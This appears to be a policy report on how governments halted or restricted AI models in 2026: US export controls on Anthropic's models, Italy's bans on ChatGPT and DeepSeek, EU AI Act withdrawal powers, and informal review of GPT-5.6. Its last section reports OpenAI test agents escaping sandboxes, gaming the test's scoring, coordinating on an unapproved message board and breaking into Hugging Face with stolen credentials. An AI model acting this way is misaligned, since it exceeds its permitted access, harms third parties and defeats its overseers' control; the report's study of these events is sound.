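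Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. With a shared scale, officials and the company would have had something more specific to argue about in June than whether the jailbreak was "serious", though the scale alone would not have settled the dispute.

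Lutnick's explanations suggest that Anthropic's promises mattered as well as the technical fix. His letter of 26 June cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June he attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He didn't say what had changed in that evaluation. Most of Anthropic's commitments concern future models, so they could have done little for Fable 5's safety that week. The halt seems to have ended in a negotiated settlement that included the fix.

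The settlement left the government's leverage intact. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in the June executive order, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that autumn that government action could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

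### Controlling weights, outputs or access

Export law is written for things that move from one party to another. Reddie observes that a hosted model's weights can stay in the United States while people abroad use its capabilities. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might claim to control, and how much an order can stop depends on which one the government chooses.

| What needs a licence | Who would be affected | Strength of the legal case |
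|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle the files, and anyone abroad seeking a copy | Strong, because the weights are themselves the technology |
| Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who request them | Arguable, if the output is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Any access to the running model | All foreign users and foreign employees | Doubtful, because remote use may not be an export |

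Only the claim to control access could justify the order Anthropic received. A control on weights alone would have left Fable 5 open to the public, and a control on outputs might have required only better filters. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as expanding the law to cover mere use.

Lutnick made the claim in an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), those letters usually concern specific customers, and public rules often follow. The letter to Anthropic instead applied to every foreign national in the world.

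The procedure helps explain the speed. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said this letter had no interagency review. He denied that it was based on a phone call and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

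### The two provisions behind the letter

Lutnick relied on a statute and on 15 CFR 744.22, a regulation that restricts exports for military intelligence purposes in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The regulation lets BIS require a licence from a particular company when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to such a use or user.

The regulation fits the stated fear of foreign intelligence services but not the breadth of the order. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using it to impose a worldwide licence requirement on every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The government might argue that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese or Russian agent can open an account from anywhere. That argument supports better identity checks much more than it explains why a British hospital or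 a Canadian programmer presented an unacceptable risk.

The statute, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before. The four members of Congress asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process that another part of the same section requires for identifying such technologies, and if not, why he was entitled to skip it. If a government has to consult and publish first, it can't close a service the same evening.

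Even if both provisions apply to the models, the provisions restrict only exports and transfers, so the government still has to show that a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export.

### Is using a model an export?

The deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to a hosted model is probably not a release. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

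BIS had taken a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. It treated remote use as outside the controls when the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions. In January 2026, the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

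The government can reply that export controls have long covered intangible technology, as Loveless (2026) points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The government's best argument specific to access is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, so that the second model acquires some of the first one's abilities. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, the government could argue that providing access is a slow way of releasing the technology.

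The regulations' treatment of ordinary software does not support the government's position. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code it can run. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. Harvard Law Review applies the same reasoning to distillation, arguing that copying a model's abilities through an API is also laborious, so the mere possibility of it should not make access a release. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it would be a poor reason to ban a foreign user from asking even one.

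Rozenshtein's theory about outputs avoids the difficulty over "release", since a model plainly releases its answers to the user. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might meet that definition. The theory is stronger than the one based on distillation, but it supports a much narrower order. The government would have to identify the controlled items, which the letter did not do, and most of Fable 5's answers would be unrelated to them. To justify taking the whole model offline, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the evidence on that is disputed.

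A court could reject the government's claim over access and still uphold a control on the weights. Anthropic could then reopen its public service, but its foreign employees would still be barred from handling the weights. The government's strongest authority under export law would therefore be over the company's own staff, although its stated concern was outsiders.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government over the order on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Legion is a US company that makes software for litigators, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It said the shutdown had instantly removed its main development tool and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

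Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and it invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute for economic sanctions. The sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion contended that this protects Fable 5 and its answers. The government could respond that the letter never barred Legion's American staff, who lost access because of how Anthropic chose to comply.

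Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Federal courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged order is withdrawn, but they can continue if the government is likely to issue a similar one. Kessler's testimony about the tools he still has could help Legion make that argument. If the case ends without a ruling on the merits, the next developer to receive such a letter will have only a few hours to decide whether to comply, still without a court decision on whether remote access is an export.

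## Closing one country's market: Italy's bans and the EU's withdrawal power

Anthropic closed two models worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality. An order limited to one country's territory is easier to obey. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, gave such an order to OpenAI in 2023 and to the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer take a general-purpose model off the market across the EU.

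### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative. On 30 March its president, acting alone, issued an urgent order, and the full board ratified it nine days later.

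The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a regulator limit or ban the processing of personal data. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the alleged failings: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT's answers were sometimes wrong about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up. None of these concerned the model's capabilities. But a chatbot cannot answer without processing what its users type, so a ban on processing the data of people in Italy was in practice a ban on offering ChatGPT there.

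OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The order took effect on receipt, and OpenAI then had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. It had good reason to act quickly, because the maximum fine was €20 million (about $22 million) or 4 percent of global revenue, whichever was higher. A €20 million fine would have equaled most of OpenAI's 2022 revenue, which company documents seen by Fortune (2023) projected at less than $30 million.

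The shutdown covered ChatGPT but apparently not other ways of using OpenAI's models. OpenAI refunded its Italian subscribers and stopped renewing their subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban*. But a user in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported that the company's API and Microsoft's Bing, whose chatbot used an OpenAI model, were still running. If the post was right, Italian businesses could keep running products they had built on the API, and anyone else could put the same questions to Bing.

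The Garante's board met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April. On 11 April it set nine conditions, listed in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI met seven of them, which it had to do by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish an explanation of how it used personal data in training and give people ways to object, correct false information and opt out. It also had to change its legal justification for training on users' data and ask users their age.

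OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, and it reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day, four weeks after closing it. It had no real solution for false information. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to make corrections, and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or through a form.

A commentary from Bocconi University argues that talking to OpenAI beforehand could have avoided the ban. The quick settlement gives this some support, since OpenAI offered to cooperate within days. But it made that offer after its service had closed, and it was less accommodating afterwards. The two remaining conditions had later deadlines, and one required a public information campaign whose content OpenAI had to agree with the Garante. OpenAI instead arranged a newspaper interview and some advertisements without consulting the Garante. The Garante objected strongly in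 May and called OpenAI's further plans below expectations in June, but ChatGPT remained available.

### What Italian programmers did

The ban took a tool away from programmers in Italy but not from those in neighboring countries, which gave economists a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied 1,786 people in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how output changed in Italy after the ban and subtracted the change in the other two countries over the same days. This should cancel out anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

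The study's main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of a release fell by about half on the first two working days of the ban, 3 and 4 April, down 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. The difference had disappeared by 5 April. The study found no effect among users who listed no organisation, and its broader measures of output did not change significantly even on the first two days.

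The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which does not repeat the result. It covered more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. The clearest fall was in how often Italians closed reported problems in projects.

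Less experienced users (those with accounts created since 2017) did better. They became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes, possibly because ChatGPT in 2023 often gave wrong answers about code that beginners struggled to spot. The 50 percent drop is therefore weak evidence that closing a chatbot damages an economy. Current models also write code much better, so neither result helps a regulator much in estimating the harm a ban would do today.

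The evidence on evasion is more useful. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites detect the server's location instead of the user's. On 3 April, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the economists' model predicted from other EU countries. The gap averaged about 21 points over the working week. Use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, also grew, but only through its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise. Traffic through those rose by about 9 percent.

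S News published download figures from Atlas VPN, a VPN seller. Italians installed the ten leading VPN apps about 4,200 times a day in March and about 21,000 times on 1 April, a rise of 404 percent. Even the higher figure is small for a country of 59 million people. The figures miss anyone who already had a VPN, and some of the new users may have wanted one for something else.

None of this shows how many Italians kept using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on actual VPN use and could not see which programmers had relied on ChatGPT before the ban. GitHub Copilot, an OpenAI-powered coding assistant, remained available throughout, so some people may have switched to it instead of evading the ban. OpenAI could not have identified every Italian user from its own records either, because a VPN could make someone in Milan appear to be in Zurich, though account histories and payment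 cards would have identified some of them.

### DeepSeek, 2025

OpenAI accepted the Garante's authority from the first day, but DeepSeek did not. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot for information about their use of personal data. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores.

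On 30 January, the Garante confirmed that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores but found that DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy, according to its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on large-scale attacks, but existing users could log in as usual. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly serving people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR. It ordered both companies to stop processing those people's data, with immediate effect and no end date. Its reasons included an incomplete privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data in China, and the lack of a legal representative in the EU.

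DeepSeek removed the app before the order arrived, so the removal is not evidence that the order worked. App stores are still a useful place to apply pressure, because Apple and Google have large businesses in Europe and cannot ignore its regulators. But removing an app from a store only prevents new downloads. People who have already installed it keep their copy, and others can use the website.

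The order bound only the two Chinese companies, not Apple, Google or Italian internet providers, so closing the website depended on a developer that denied the Garante had any power over it. The Garante could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but both are difficult to enforce against companies in China that have no representative in the EU. Italian internet providers could block the website without the developer's help if an authority ordered them to. Users could get around this with a VPN as easily as they got around OpenAI's own block, and they could also run DeepSeek's downloadable models without visiting the site.

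### From Italian orders to a European power

Italy could act alone against OpenAI in 2023 because the company had no recognised establishment in the EU. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary gained that status in February 2024, which made the Irish regulator the lead authority under the GDPR. The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million that November over the original complaints and the failed information campaign. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, reports that the court annulled the fine in March 2026 because the case belonged in Ireland, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Developers with a European office now deal mainly with one privacy regulator, though other national regulators can still take urgent provisional measures.

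*Article 88* of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. National authorities can only ask it to act. According to the Commission, the rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market (a "provider" in the act), wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

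The Commission would normally begin with Article 91, which lets it demand a provider's technical documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the Commission must specify what access it wants and by when, and may set a minimum connection speed so that a provider cannot frustrate testing with a slow one. The law firm CMS noted that under the draft rules, access could include source code, weights and the computers that host the model.

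Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to the European Commission's published text, it can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no such precondition for withdrawal, a harsher step, and requires only that any request be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, and the Commission can settle the matter by making the provider's own commitments binding.

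The act defines withdrawal and recall for finished AI systems but not for the models inside them. If the same definitions apply to models, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also requires getting the product back from customers who already have it or disabling it. The two differ little for a hosted model, because the provider can refuse every request from the EU. Recall would matter more where business customers hold their own copies.

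A provider that refuses the Commission's request can be fined under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it withholds information or denies access for an evaluation. The Commission cannot shut down the service directly, so even under this law the developer has to do it.

Providers also have rights that Anthropic lacked in June 2026. *Article 94* gives them the protections in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal. It must also give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. The provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends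 it.

As of early December 2026, there were no reports of the Commission using Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to PPC Land, full enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 begins only in August 2027. Few of those models will still be at the frontier by then.

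### What a closed market reaches

A market ban is most effective when a service depends on something inside the country. A developer can close accounts registered there and stop taking payments from local bank cards. App stores can remove an app for one country only. Business customers are even easier to cut off, because they must obey local law themselves. A bank in Milan cannot openly build its customer service on a model that its supplier is banned from selling in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky also point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks.

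How much of a market an order closes depends on whether it applies to one product or to the underlying model. Italy's 2023 order concerned data processed through ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models were still available in other ways. A withdrawal under Article 93 would apply to the model, so it should also cover the API and any cloud company or search engine that offers it to Europeans.

After a national ban, the developer can still serve users in other countries and train a successor abroad. It can also use the withdrawn model in its own research, which the AI Act largely exempts before a model goes on the market. Inside the country, the ban stops casual users but not people willing to spend ten minutes installing a VPN. That may be acceptable to a privacy regulator, which aims to protect most people's data. It is less useful for preventing someone from planning a cyberattack with the model, because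 an attacker has more reason than most to install a VPN and can also attack Italian computers from another country.

### Whether one market can change a developer everywhere

Defenders of market bans reply that a developer will change its product for everyone rather than lose a large group of customers. OpenAI's behaviour in 2023 partly supports them, because one national regulator's order led it to change ChatGPT for much of Europe within a month. The Garante had required most of the new privacy tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI gave all European users a way to keep their conversations out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It also made some changes available outside Europe, VelvetMag (2023) reported.

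Italy's own market probably explains only part of that. France, Germany and Ireland were also looking into ChatGPT, and Europe's privacy regulators had set up a joint task force, so OpenAI had to consider that several countries might ban it. The required changes were also modest. OpenAI wrote notices, built forms and added an age check, but the Garante did not require it to retrain or replace the model before reopening. DeepSeek faced the same law, denied that it applied, and gave up its place in the Italian app stores.

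A developer is likely to make a change worldwide when the change costs less than the market is worth and one version of the product is simpler to run than two. Many safety measures could meet both conditions, especially in the EU, which is a far more valuable market than Italy alone. If the Commission demanded stronger protection against jailbreaks, for example, a developer might well prefer to build it once and use it everywhere.

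An order to stop gives the developer no such reason to do more than the order requires. It can comply by refusing European requests, and if it has more demand than computing power, it can sell the freed capacity to customers elsewhere. Threatening withdrawal may therefore be more useful than ordering it, as long as the regulator wants a change that the developer can make. If the Commission decided that a model was too dangerous to run at all, it could keep the model off the European market, but stopping it elsewhere would require the cooperation of the developer's home government.

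## Permission withheld before release: US government review in 2026

The companies with the strongest models are American, so the US government has the best chance of stopping a model everywhere. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict two models that were already on sale. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. No statute required OpenAI to wait, and nobody had to switch anything off because the model had not yet been released to the public.

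### The order of 2 June

Newsday reported that President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after postponing a similar one, which he feared could weaken America's technological lead. The new version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, then work with them to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their cyber abilities, so a developer cannot tell from published rules which models officials want to see. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently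 not count.

In the White House text, the 30 days are measured back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The text sets no limit on the time between the partner release and a public launch, so officials could keep to the 30 days and still ask a developer to stay at the partner stage for months.

In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have made review compulsory without a statute, and the order invoked none.

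### The request to OpenAI

GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework, which was not due until 1 August. The Information reported that on 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company would release the model only to a small group because the government had asked it to. Two White House offices made the request, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

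The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It covered the flagship version, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentioned only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part.

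OpenAI placed Sol below the "critical" level of its cyber risk scale. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch, so the request changed what the company did. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

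### Access lists and the unpublished framework

Developers had previously chosen their own early users, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar cybersecurity programme, Daybreak. In mid-July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. The administration had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and fix software flaws. One unnamed source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access to new models. The June order had expected developers and officials to choose partners together, so a government veto would be a large change.

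A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. The official described testing and meetings with government experts as voluntary, and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is a fair statement of the law, since the request did not bind OpenAI, but it is a much less convincing account of what happened with GPT-5.6, given what Altman told his employees about customer-by-customer approval.

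The framework that the June order called for remained unpublished. In mid-October, Conner's list of open questions still included which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could keep bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute from testing new models before launch.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or entered other organisations' systems.

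The accord asks each company for four layers of control, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
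- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord mentions possible future laws but creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The companies agreed on dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

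*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The four layers also give nobody outside the company the power to delay a launch. If an auditor found that the controls had failed, the board committee would be responsible for getting them fixed, but the company could release the model in the meantime. The accord might give officials better evidence for a halt, but they would still need another way to impose one.

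### Why companies went along

OpenAI had just watched the government take Anthropic's models offline. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 against the administration's wishes, it could reasonably have expected a letter like the one Anthropic received. The legal basis for such a letter is doubtful, but a court would probably take weeks to say so, and the developer's customers would not have the model in the meantime.

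The government is also a large customer. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that the Pentagon, during its dispute with Anthropic, signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection as it expanded its use of AI. These companies could lose business if they fall out with the administration.

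Altman told staff that going along with the request was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's treatment, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for American Progress calls the export controls on Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every later model, though it infers this from the order of events and cites no explicit threat to OpenAI. These two explanations for OpenAI's cooperation can both be true, since cooperating is the quickest route to a launch partly because officials have shown that they can stop one.

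Developers can have their own reasons for a limited release. Anthropic restricted an early version of Mythos to selected partners in April, before the executive order existed. Informal pressure is likely to work best on a company that is already worried about its model, or at least wants something from the US government, and it gives the government little leverage over a developer in China.

### What holding a model back achieves

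For 12 days, only about 20 known companies could use GPT-5.6, rather than anyone with an account. This meant far fewer people could attack its safeguards or use it to attack others, and OpenAI could trace misuse to a named organisation. OpenAI kept testing the safeguards during the preview, with outside experts trying to break them. It had already run automated searches for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip.

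Partners could also use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had access to it. But few large organisations can find and fix many flaws and distribute the repairs in 12 days, and everyone not on the list had to wait. OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from "cyber defenders" as well as ordinary users, and said it should not become the long-term default.

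A hold before launch harms customers much less than a sudden shutdown like the one that led Legion LegalTech to sue. Nobody outside the preview yet depended on GPT-5.6, and the public could still use OpenAI's earlier models.

The benefit lasts only until someone else offers similar abilities. On 17 July, three weeks after the preview began, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, CNBC reported. If the US government had held back GPT-5.6 for six months, American defenders would have gone without it, while attackers could probably have used a Chinese model.

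The request also left OpenAI holding the weights, which someone could steal. Its employees could still use the model, and the company could work on the next one. The partners had access through OpenAI's API, its coding tool Codex, and Amazon's Bedrock platform. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that they could even use versions with relaxed safeguards, so the hold only limited these more dangerous versions to organisations that the government trusted, each of which might have many employees.

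Government review can add its own risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems that collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become targets.

### Is informal permission better than none?

The argument for informal review is that Congress has not provided a formal one and the models keep improving. The Congressional Research Service thinks early access could help officials find vulnerabilities and routes to misuse before a model's public release. The main weaknesses it identifies are that a major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the danger. In the case of GPT-5.6, the review delayed OpenAI's broad launch by only about two weeks.

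Critics on both the left and the right have called the arrangement licensing in disguise. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had created an "involuntary" system of preapproval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees, though it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that one administration sets the standards, the access list and the release date in secret. Hypothetically, officials could give one party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other's, or hold back a model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Outsiders would struggle to detect either while the rules and the list stay secret.

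Other critics dislike the delay itself. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limiting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. David Sacks, who had defended the export controls on Anthropic in June, reacted to Kimi K3 in July by writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." The twelve-day delay was too short to make much difference to that race. The objection would be stronger if every new model faced an open-ended wait, which the June order's text does not rule out.

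An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order. Legion could sue over the Commerce Department's letter because it was an official act with a stated legal basis. A company left off the GPT-5.6 list had no such document to contest, and the government could reply that OpenAI had chosen its own partners. The executive order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Just Security expected courts to block a compulsory permit system that had no plausible statutory basis, but courts may never hear such a case if developers comply with requests.

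A short hold on a model with strong hacking abilities is probably safer than no review at all, especially when the developer is willing. But it is a poor basis for a permanent system because it works only while developers agree to it. The government could also remove much of the arbitrariness by publishing who makes the decision, how long a hold can last and how a developer can contest it, while keeping its cyber tests classified. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

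## Use inside the company: OpenAI's test agents and the limits of market law

While the US government was holding GPT-5.6 back from the public, OpenAI was testing it inside the company, along with a research model it never meant to release. On 8 July 2026, the day officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, agents in OpenAI's tests reached the public internet. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task by itself, using software tools. Within five days the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The government's request had not covered OpenAI's own use of its models.

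### Who stopped the agents

OpenAI switched off some of its models' safeguards to measure their full ability to find and exploit software flaws, and relied on isolated test environments (sandboxes) to contain the models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped the sandboxes, found other people's login details exposed online, and used some of them to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they downloaded private code. The research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 agents also took part.

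*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours, agents found a way to cheat throughout the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats. According to METR's full report, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

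OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the test, and they let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal software service and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
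| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it stops the test |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the research model's family has stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another checkpoint from that family and shuts it down |

OpenAI's own staff stopped the test 12 days after the agents reached the internet and a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials. The best opportunity to prevent the attack was probably on 27 June, when staff had traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

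The shutdown was also slow. In June, Anthropic had closed Fable 5 to the public in less than five hours. After OpenAI began to contain the incident, it took about three days to shut down its research model and six more to find the last checkpoint, which had little traffic. A company controls the few access points to a public service, but researchers can keep copies of an experimental model in several places and use them in many separate jobs. Emergency controls may also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch failed when another OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

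### What a government could have ordered in July

No authority knew about the agents in time to stop them. Even if one had, it would have struggled to find a legal power to do so. The Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but export controls would have kept only foreign employees away from the model. California's SB 53 gives the state no power to stop internal use. The European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August.

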